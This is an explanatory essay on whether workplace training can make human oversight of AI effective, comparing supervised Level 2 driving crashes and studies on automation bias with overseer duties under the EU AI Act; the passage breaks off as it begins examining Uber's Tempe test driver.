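# Can workplace training make human oversight of AI effective where driver education did not?

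## Car owners and workplace overseers: the two settings compared

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches an AI system and corrects or stops it when it errs. It is one of the main safeguards in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk. It works only if the person notices the error. Drivers have supervised partly automated cars for years, and researchers and crash investigators have found that they often stop paying attention, including some who knew that the car could not drive itself.

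The owner of a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead must watch the road in case the car misses something. A recruiter at a company that uses an AI system to rank job applicants may be assigned to check the rankings before the company rejects anyone. Both spend most of their time watching a machine get things right. The car owner's attention can drift even when she knows the system's limits, so a training course may not keep the recruiter alert either. The main reason to think it might is that the recruiter has an employer, who can do much more than provide a manual.

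### The terms

The car owner uses Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed at the same time but requires the driver to watch the road at all times. The level comes from a scale that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving), set by the engineering standards body SAE International. Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist are both Level 2, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body.

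The recruiter is an overseer, a person assigned to watch an AI system's operation or outputs and to correct or stop it. His company is the deployer, which the AI Act defines as an organisation or person using an AI system under its authority, except for personal non-professional activity. AI literacy is the skills and knowledge needed to use an AI system in an informed way and to know its risks. The recruiter has some AI literacy if he knows, for example, that the ranking system was trained on past hires and may rank people with unusual careers lower.

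Psychologists distinguish several ways a person watching a machine can fail, and three matter here. Vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals as a monitoring task goes on. For example, a guard watching security screens catches most intruders in the first half hour and fewer in the third. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. After two hundred sensible rankings, the recruiter no longer opens the CVs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of relying on one's own checking or judgement. Here the recruiter opens the CV and thinks the candidate is strong, but then sees the low score and decides he must have missed something.

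In practice, the vigilance decrement and deference to the system overlap, and an investigator looking back at an accident can rarely tell which was involved. But the remedies differ. Shorter shifts should help against the vigilance decrement but would do little for a recruiter who reads every CV carefully and then defers to the score.

### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

Three articles of the Act are relevant to the recruiter. Article 4, which the EU amended in 2026, concerns measures to build AI literacy among the people who operate AI systems for an organisation. Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system, such as software for ranking job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the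 article mentions by name. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign overseers who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and the necessary support, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 26*. For hiring systems, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027.

None of these duties, including training and keeping logs, apply to a woman driving her own car to the shops, because she is not legally a deployer. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* reproduces beside the article, excludes anyone who uses an AI system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The car maker is not the deployer either, because it built the system but she is the one using it, so no one has the role for her that the employer has for the recruiter.

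The exclusion depends on the activity, so the boundary is less clear than the two examples suggest. A firm that gave the same car to its sales staff would look much more like a deployer. The driver in the best-known Level 2 crash was travelling between jobs in a car he had bought himself.

### What happened in cars

That crash took place near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, when a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove at 74 mph into the side of a truck turning across the road. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip from the car's own data in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The automation never identified the truck. The driver neither braked nor steered, although both he and the truck driver could see far enough to have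 prevented the collision. Autopilot had been active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

The dashboard displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, and a chime followed six of them. The system never reached its second chime, so the driver evidently touched the wheel each time and then let go again. He could do that without looking at the road. The NTSB concluded that steering-wheel force is a poor proxy for attention, because driving is a visual task. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because it let him disengage for so long.

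Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads. The Williston driver did neither, and the NTSB could not tell whether he didn't know the guidance or didn't heed it. Better instruction would help a driver who didn't know the guidance, but it is much less clear that it would help one who knew it and didn't follow it. The investigators did find "a lack of understanding of system limitations" alongside the overreliance, so supporters of driver education can still attribute the crash to too little training.

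The crash in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018 is harder to read that way. Another Model S was following a large vehicle in a carpool lane when that vehicle moved aside, and behind it stood a parked fire truck. With nothing left to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its preset speed and hit the truck at about 31 mph. Nobody reported an injury. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* again found inattention and overreliance, together with a design that permitted the driver to disengage. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. (The sensor registers force, and the driver said that he kept a light touch on the wheel, so the true contact time may have been longer.)

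This driver had bought the car privately and had not read the manual, though a salesman at a Tesla dealership had shown him how to use the technology. He had also researched the system before buying and had used it for about six months. He told the NTSB that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car did not fully drive itself. So he knew in general that the system was limited, but he may not have known the manual's specific warning that the car might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way.

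Two crashes cannot show how common such lapses are, since investigators only arrive when something has gone wrong. Tesla replied to the Culver City findings that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" (Fortune, 2019). That comparison is also weak, because Tesla intends the system mainly for highways, where crashes per mile are rarer whoever is driving, and Tesla did not mention adjusting for road type in its statement.

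Test-track experiments address the question more directly, because every driver receives instruction and meets the same hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments by a team at Volvo Cars, in which 106 people supervised highly reliable automation for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

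Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the video of those 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Sixteen of the drivers had received written instructions and 60 had received detailed classroom training. The instruction covered the system's limits and gave examples of situations in which the driver would have to act, including objects in the lane. During the drive, a test leader in the back seat watched each driver's eyes on video and triggered a warning after long or repeated glances away. When the lead car pulled out, the drivers had about three seconds to respond. Their own car neither braked nor warned them, and some hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. Crash rates were similar whether the object was a garbage bag or an inflatable car,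 so the result can't be explained by drivers not minding a collision with a bag.

Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although they had been told otherwise within the previous hour or so. This seems closer to automation bias than to a lapse of vigilance, because they saw the problem and waited for the machine to deal with it. This part of the driving evidence carries over most easily to an office, where the overseer will usually have the faulty output in front of him. However, inattention may also have contributed to the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same drives, in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour.

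There are two reasons for caution. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they reported it afterwards, and a person who has just driven into a stationary car has an obvious reason to say that he trusted the system. More importantly, all 76 drivers received instruction. The experiments therefore show that instruction was not enough for about a quarter of them, but not how many of the other 55 would have crashed without it.

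Half an hour on a track also doesn't show how people's behavior changes as they get used to a system. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, 2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist and filmed them for a month of ordinary driving. The longer the volunteers used the system, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. After correcting errors in its staff's coding of the video, IIHS reported that drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning.

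The same research group has since extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups, the first of which was the original ten (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*). Every driver had about 90 minutes of individual training beforehand, including a drive with a researcher in the car. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on distractions involving eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, adjusting the controls, eating or grooming. The figures come from the article's earlier working paper, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024).

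| Group | Emphasis of the training | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Limits of the system | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | Limits of the system | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | Benefits of the system | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

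For the first fortnight after a training session on the system's limits, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, but this did not last. Group C, whose training emphasized the benefits, was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The study cannot show whether the training caused this difference, because group C also had newer software and drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups.

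The percentages are also based on limited data. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving. In group A, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist roughly tripled between the two halves of the month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 11.2, which just includes no change. The data are also older than the publication date suggests, as the team collected them between November 2016 and May 2019. Still, the direction of the results agrees with the other driving evidence. In a simulator, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later with Level 2 assistance than when driving manually.

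With Pilot Assist on, group B drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time, but the share of time they spent on activities such as eating and grooming rose from about 1% to 24%. A steering-wheel sensor would have classified them as attentive. An employer who measures only whether the recruiter has clicked "reviewed" would make the same mistake of treating a physical action as proof of attention.

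### Four powers an employer has

A car maker's hold on its drivers mostly ends with the sale, and in Culver City the driver had bought his car from someone else. An employer can do four things that a car maker cannot:

- Select: it can choose who oversees the system, and move people who turn out to be bad at it.
- Train: it can make a course compulsory, repeat it, and keep anyone who fails away from the system.
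- Supervise: a manager can watch the work as it goes on, limit its pace and length, and step in.
- Audit: it can go back over past decisions, compare them with the right answers, and act on what it finds.

The AI Act gives some of these powers a firmer legal basis than others. The power to select and train overseers follows fairly directly from Article 26(2). Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the AI system's operation, and Article 26(6) requires it to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. As the European Commission sets them out, both paragraphs concern the AI system. A deployer could also use the logs to check on its overseers, but neither paragraph requires this.

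Car makers have some substitutes for workplace supervision. The NTSB records that after the Williston crash, Tesla changed its software so that a driver who received three alerts lost automated steering for an hour or until he restarted the car. This is mild discipline, since the driver can end the lockout himself. Tesla also holds detailed data from its cars, and the investigators relied on the company to retrieve and interpret them. It can therefore establish what a driver did before a crash, but it cannot call him in to review the previous week's driving.

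The driving studies tried some of the measures on the employer's list. Drivers in the Swedish experiments and the Boston field trial were trained, but only before they set out. Those on the track also had a form of supervision, from a test leader who could see where they were looking but not what they expected the car to do. No one chose the drivers for their aptitude, reviewed their performance with them week after week, or took poor performers off the job. Companies that test automated cars on public roads can do all of this with their employees. Uber was one of these companies, and its own test driver was behind the wheel in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

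## The arguments: why the workplace might change the result, and why it might not

A company that assigns people to check an AI system can select, train, supervise and audit them, but it isn't obvious which of these powers matters most. Research on oversight offers support for three views. The first is that training can succeed at work although it failed on the road, because an employer can train people much more thoroughly than a car maker can. The second is that attention fails in offices for the same reasons as in cars, and training will not fix it in either place. The third is that the workplace does help, but mainly because an employer can change the overseer's workload, tools and supervision.

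### The training position

Someone who holds this position can accept everything in the driving studies and still argue as follows:

1. Drivers learned about the system's limits but got little practice in catching its failures.
2. People who have practised catching failures check more and miss less.
3. An employer can provide this practice, repeat it, and take people who still miss failures off the job.
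4. Much oversight at work concerns separate cases, which the overseer can reread, whereas a driver may have three seconds.
5. So training can make oversight effective at work, even though it did not do so in cars.

The evidence that practice with failures helps comes largely from a series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology. In one, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When one of its five subsystems developed a fault, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the cause and proposed a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could measure how much each student checked. The students also had to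 keep up with two smaller tasks at the same time.

The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half the students also practised with an aid that stayed silent during two of ten faults, and an experimenter then told them how many faults they had detected. The other half practised with an aid that never failed. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures.

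That is roughly eight people against two, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But it is the right comparison for the case for training. The students who missed the fault had received a clear warning, about the same as the drivers on Volvo's test track received, and it helped them little. On this reading, the driving studies show that warnings don't work but provide little evidence about rehearsal.

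Rehearsal helped only the first time the aid missed a fault. When the aid missed another a little later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it), because by then the unrehearsed students had met a real failure. Preventing the first miss could still matter a lot to an employer, since an applicant may lose a job because of it. The recruiter may also never learn of the mistake, because a wrongly rejected applicant goes away, whereas a fault on a spacecraft soon shows up in the readings.

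In the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had learned not to rely on the aid to raise the alarm still trusted its diagnoses. An earlier experiment in the same laboratory, also with 24 people, tested rehearsing false diagnoses instead. Bahner and colleagues report that participants who rehearsed them later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

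Rehearsal seems to protect mainly against the type of failure rehearsed, so an employer must know in advance how its system fails. The hiring company could give the recruiter practice with rankings that undervalue unusual careers, because it already suspects that problem, but it can't do the same for a fault nobody has noticed yet.

A larger experiment with the same simulator suggests that seeing an aid fail once can make people less likely to follow its wrong advice later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students who had all first passed a test in diagnosing faults without the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, and 20% of those who had never seen it fail followed the advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had.

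| Correct diagnoses just before the final, wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Most of the benefit came from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. Among those who had seen twenty, the two groups hardly differed. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit wears off, and the researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. Whether it wears off matters because a system at work may go for weeks without an obvious mistake. If it does wear off, supporters of training can reasonably reply that an employer, unlike a car maker, can repeat the exercise every month.

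Training also has a prominent place in the most careful account of what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if he meets four conditions:

- Causal power: he can change what the system does or what follows from it. A recruiter whose objections the company ignores lacks this.
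- Epistemic access: he knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: he can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep his attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions: he actually wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that outweighs this.

Each of the four conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, from stop buttons to exhaustion, and mark which conditions each one affects. Training is the only factor marked as helping with all four. It can teach overseers what errors look like, how to intervene, how to notice that their minds are wandering, and what their job is for. The list also includes conscientiousness, a fairly stable trait, which is a reason to think that an employer's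 power to select overseers helps.

However, this is a reasoned judgement about what training could do in principle, and they note elsewhere that the measured benefits of training have been inconsistent. Their account also allows for failures that no training could fix. If overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, they say, the oversight is ineffective, however well the person understands the vehicles.

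### Deciding each case and monitoring a running system

The training position relies on the claim that overseers at work have time to reread a case, which is true of some of them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw the relevant distinction by asking what happens if the human does nothing. In some arrangements the process can't produce a decision without the human's contribution, and they compare this human to a gate. In others, where they compare the human to a switch, the system goes ahead by default but the human can step in to stop or change the result.

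The recruiter is a gate if the hiring company may not reject anyone until he signs off, even if signing off is routine. If the software sends out rejections by itself and he can halt them from a dashboard, he is a switch. The two roles can look very similar on a screen. On an older ten-step scale of automation, a computer that acts if the human approves is only one step away from a computer that acts unless the human vetoes it in time, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these steps.

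A driver using Level 2 assistance is a switch, because the car's mistakes take effect unless she corrects them. The driving evidence therefore applies most directly to people who monitor a running system. A person's role can also differ between functions of the same car. In Baum and Laux's example, an automated vehicle asks for confirmation before changing lanes but picks its own route unless someone overrides it. Its emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, so a person can influence it only by adjusting its settings beforehand.

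The difference matters because a recruiter who looks away for five minutes delays decisions if he must sign off on each case, but lets them go out unchecked if he is monitoring a dashboard. Fatigue over a long shift is therefore the more serious threat to monitoring, while someone who decides each case is more exposed to automation bias.

In an intermediate arrangement, the overseer reviews a batch of decisions later. If the company holds the batch until he has finished, he can still correct every case in it. If the decisions have already gone out, he can only improve future ones, for instance by having the software adjusted. That would help the employer but do little for applicants who have already received their decisions.

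Supporters of training are right that overseers at work can have more time than drivers, but only where the decision waits for the overseer and the employer lets it wait. A recruiter who has to approve two hundred rankings by five o'clock has little more freedom to reread them than someone watching a dashboard, even though each ranking formally needs his approval. Lack of time was also not the only problem in cars. Some of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's track had been looking at the object and expected the car to deal with it.

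### The limits position

The opposing argument starts from how people allocate attention:

1. People check a reliable system less and less, because other work competes for their attention and checking seldom turns anything up.
2. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instruction prevents it.
3. Overseers at work also have reliable systems and other things to do.
4. So training will not make them dependable, whatever it did or did not do for drivers.

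The standard source for the first two premises is Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. It traces both complacency and automation bias, which earlier work had mostly treated separately, to how people divide their attention between tasks.

The recruiter has to arrange interviews and answer managers as well as check rankings. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises in this situation, when tasks that a person must do by hand compete with the automated one. Since the rankings are nearly always sensible, a minute spent on interviews usually achieves more than a minute spent rereading CVs, so at first it is reasonable for him to shift some of his time. Nothing bad follows, because most of the rankings he didn't check were fine. His trust in the system grows, he skips a few more, and again nothing happens.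 Parasuraman and Manzey call the result "learned carelessness".

Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop, with a second loop working against it. When the overseer sees the system fail, his trust drops sharply and recovers only slowly. But he rarely sees a reliable system fail, so improving the software makes him worse at catching the errors that remain. A driver whose car has handled every bend for six months is in the same situation.

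The Berlin experiments confirm only part of this account. Trust rose while the aid kept working and fell after a failure. But in neither experiment did participants check noticeably less as the session went on. In the larger one, students who had never seen a failure still looked at 92% of the readings they needed, compared with 97% among those who had. The participants were paid volunteers working for about two hours or less on a task they had just learned, so habits may not have had time to form. The field trial in Boston, where drivers became more distracted over several weeks, is better evidence that habits change, though it has far fewer controls.

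Another finding from the larger experiment is a problem for the training position. Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and only six had skipped readings that would have exposed it. The other five had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five seemed to have looked without taking in what they saw, a failure that Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A course that teaches the recruiter always to open the CV would not prevent this failure.

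Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both occur in experts, including airline pilots, and automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. If that is right, an employer can't solve the problem by hiring more experienced people or by having two people look at the same score.

Manzey co-wrote both this review and the experiments in which rehearsal worked. The review and the experiments are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Rehearsed students missed fewer failures, but some still missed one, and most still followed a wrong diagnosis of a type they had not rehearsed. "Simple practice" presumably also means more hours with the system rather than practice with planned failures. Much of the disagreement between the two positions is then about how low the remaining error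 rate must be. If training helped overseers catch three-quarters of the errors they now miss, applicants would benefit, even though the training would not prevent automation bias in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense. A hospital with one fatal error a year might want a larger reduction.

The premise that offices resemble cockpits and cars needs separate support, and Green (2021) provides some in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. The paper surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people can't reliably carry out the oversight the policies describe.

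Green's examples matter here because they mostly concern individual cases. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a tool that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. The judge can reread the case before deciding. If oversight fails even then, having time to reread is not enough to make it effective.

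But the officials in these examples fail in different ways. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate, which looks like the trust that drivers place in their cars. US judges did almost the opposite. They frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training people to distrust the algorithm might help the police officers but make the judges' decisions even worse, so a course would have to teach people when to override as well as how.

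Green also mentions a counterexample. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Supporters of the limits position can accept this as an exception, but it shows that professionals sometimes succeed at the task. None of these examples compares officials who had practised with failures against officials who had not. They show how oversight usually turns out, so supporters of the training position can still answer that employers usually train people badly.

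Green's other objection would hold even if training worked moderately well. He argues that requirements for human oversight create "a false sense of security", because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm and point to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes. That official then takes the blame when something goes wrong. A training certificate could make this worse, since the employer could then say the recruiter knew about automation bias and accepted the score anyway.

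### The job-design position

Those who accept much of this evidence need not conclude that the workplace is no better than the road. They can argue that training is only one of the things an employer controls:

1. Whether an overseer catches an error depends on his skill, but also on how much time he has, which cases he looks at, whether he can act on what he finds, and whether anyone checks his work.
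2. An employer can change all of these, and a car maker can change few of them for its customers.
3. Training mostly affects skill and, perhaps only for a while, attention.
4. So the workplace can produce better oversight than the road, but mostly through supervision, staffing and the design of the task.

Green goes furthest in this direction, proposing to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision and show good evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval.

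A private company could adopt the demand for evidence more easily than the public review, because it has no electorate to ask. A hiring company that followed it would test whether its recruiters catch wrong rankings before relying on them to do so, and would drop the software if they couldn't. This is a stricter standard than training everyone and recording attendance.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that keeps the individual overseer but adds other people, in at least three layers of oversight. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient. Developers check results across many patients to see whether the system has become less accurate, and a compliance officer can require the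 hospital to have the system retrained. Under the framework, a senior radiologist also audits diagnoses, and the time available for reviewing AI outputs counts as part of the oversight.

The layers matter because some errors are hard to see one case at a time. Suppose the ranking software takes a few points off anyone who has had a career break. Each ranking looks defensible, so even an excellent recruiter may approve them all. An analyst comparing several thousand rankings would find the pattern in an afternoon, but training would not let the recruiter see it in individual cases. Gaube and colleagues still expect an organisation to assign overseers explicitly and train them for the role. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real ability to do it.

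*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly divides the causes of automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. CSET uses Tesla as its example for users, where the factors include a person's knowledge of the technology and confidence in it. Training acts mainly on those factors. An employer has most to add on technical design and organisation.

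Experts' own experience of the work also suggests that they often lack time rather than skill. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, which is less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that made them choose what to check, such as looking for points awarded where they knew the AI was weak, or concentrating on borderline grades.

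Faas and colleagues connect this with research on what makes any job bearable, in particular a model of whether work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and control, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They derive twelve recommendations for the screens that overseers use. The workshops recorded what people thought of the task, and people may catch no more errors in a more pleasant job. But the participants were checking material from their own fields and still spread their time too thinly to do it well.

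Job design can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability might make overseers more careful, but if a recruiter has to file a report every time he overrides a score, he may leave doubtful scores alone. If he is also the manager whose targets depend on filling the post quickly, he has a reason not to find problems. A more promising change is to have him form his own view of an applicant before he sees the score, so the score can't influence his first reading. But this takes longer, and people tend to like such systems less.

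### An invented day's work

A simple calculation shows why these positions can disagree about training even if they agree about the facts. Suppose that the recruiter has 480 minutes to approve 200 rankings. A full check takes 6 minutes and a glance takes 20 seconds. Checking everything fully would take 1,200 minutes, or two and a half working days, so he has to glance at most of them. If he fully checks *x* cases and glances at the rest, the time he needs in minutes is

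6*x* + (200 − *x*)/3 ≤ 480

which gives *x* ≤ 72.9. He can fully check 72 cases at most.

If 2 of the 200 rankings are wrong each day and he picks the 72 cases to check at random, those cases will contain an average of 2 × 72/200 = 0.72 errors. On about four days in ten, both errors will be in cases he only glances at. If he never catches an error at a glance but catches 60% of the errors in the cases he checks fully, he will catch an average of 0.43 of the 2 errors each day.

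An employer could improve this in several ways. The table uses invented but moderate figures for each.

| Change | Cases fully checked | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Training raises detection in a full check from 60% to 90% | 72 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Training cuts a full check from 6 minutes to 4 | 112 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| A second overseer takes half the cases | 156 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
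| Better selection puts 80% of the errors among the 72 | 72 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Better selection, and training raises detection to 90% | 72 | 1.60 | 1.44 |

Even with perfect training in how to check a case, the recruiter would catch at most 0.72 errors a day, because he never properly looks at the other cases. A second overseer or a better choice of cases does more than either type of training on its own. In the last row, the same improvement in detection that catches 0.22 more errors a day when cases are random catches 0.48 more when they are well chosen, because well-chosen cases are more likely to contain errors. An employer who fixes the workload problem therefore has more reason to train people.

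Choosing the cases is the difficult part. Sterz and colleagues describe a tool that would set aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, so the overseer could concentrate on the rest. But then someone has to trust the tool. If the company sends the recruiter only the rankings to which the software assigns low confidence, he will never see the mistakes in its high-confidence rankings. If only 10% of the errors were among his 72 cases, he would catch 0.12 errors a day, which is much worse than choosing at random. A sensible employer would therefore keep some random checks.

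Training and selection also overlap more than the table suggests. A course that teaches the recruiter which rankings to suspect improves his choice of cases, if his employer lets him choose. And the calculation assumes that his 72nd check is as careful as his first. On the limits position, this is the weakest assumption, because after seventy correct rankings he may see nothing wrong with the next CV, whatever it contains.

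### What each position predicts

If supporters of workplace training are right, people who have practised with failures should catch clearly more errors than people who have only been warned about them, and the difference should last for months if the employer repeats the exercise. The difference should also appear among professionals doing their own work, for example in trials where physicians receive faulty AI advice. Well-trained test drivers should have few lapses even when nobody is watching them. Evidence that people accept wrong outputs after an ordinary AI literacy course would only partly count against this position, because its supporters can say that the course didn't include practice with failures.

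If the limits position is right, trained professionals will keep missing errors, and will miss a larger share of them as errors become rarer. Experience will not help them much. Training may help somewhat, but not enough to reduce misses to a level the employer would accept in any other safety measure. A job in which well-trained people reliably caught rare errors for years would be strong evidence against this position, especially if they did so without unusual supervision.

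If the job-design position is right, employers should be able to improve oversight without changing the training, by adding a second person, shortening shifts, monitoring the overseers or putting known errors among their cases. Employers that rely on training alone should do little better than car makers. If these job changes made no difference to trained staff, that would be strong evidence against the position.

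Employers cannot use some of their most plentiful evidence to distinguish between these views. If a recruiter changes only 1% of the software's rankings, she may be deferring to it, or it may be right 99% of the time. To tell which, someone has to know the correct answer in at least some cases. A crash is clearer evidence because the error is not in doubt. When a trained employee fails to prevent one, the important question is what her employer was doing besides training her.

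## A crash investigation: the trained test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. Uber had selected her, trained her, set rules for her work, and pointed a camera at her. These are the four powers that a car maker lacks, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes in detail how Uber used them.

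Uber's self-driving division had fitted the Volvo with a system meant to reach Level 4, at which a car drives itself within a set area and nobody has to watch. In 2018 the system was still in development, so a test driver had to watch the road at all times. Her task was close to that of a Tesla owner using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, because the car's mistakes took effect unless she stepped in, but she was employed to do it.

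### How Uber chose and trained its test drivers

Candidates had to be at least 21 and have one to three years of driving experience, depending on their age. Uber allowed at most three minor traffic violations and no major ones in the previous three years, and no serious ones, such as drunk driving, in the previous seven. Vasquez had two speeding violations in the three years before she started in June 2017, and no reportable crashes in the previous decade. A clean record is much better evidence that someone drives safely than that she can watch a car drive itself for hours.

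The training lasted at least three weeks. In the first week, trainees spent three days in a classroom on Uber's policies and procedures and two days getting used to the car. In the second week, they drove on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. They also learned the system's limits and how to sit with their hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake. Anyone who passed a written test and a driving test then spent a week on public roads with a mentor, who decided whether they were ready. Vasquez completed all of this and later took some refresher classes.

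Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a feature based on interviews with Vasquez and her colleagues, reports that the instructors also programmed the cars to make mistakes, so that trainees had to take over quickly, and dropped those who did badly. Similar practice helped the students in the Berlin experiments, and Uber even rehearsed the right hazard, so supporters of training can't dismiss the case by saying that Uber only warned its staff. They can, however, point out that Vasquez did these exercises the summer before the crash. The NTSB records that she attended refresher classes, but not whether these included practice with failures.

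By the night of the crash, the driver had completed the 11-mile test route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The reward was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could assess without knowing where she looked while the car was moving.

### The rules and the camera

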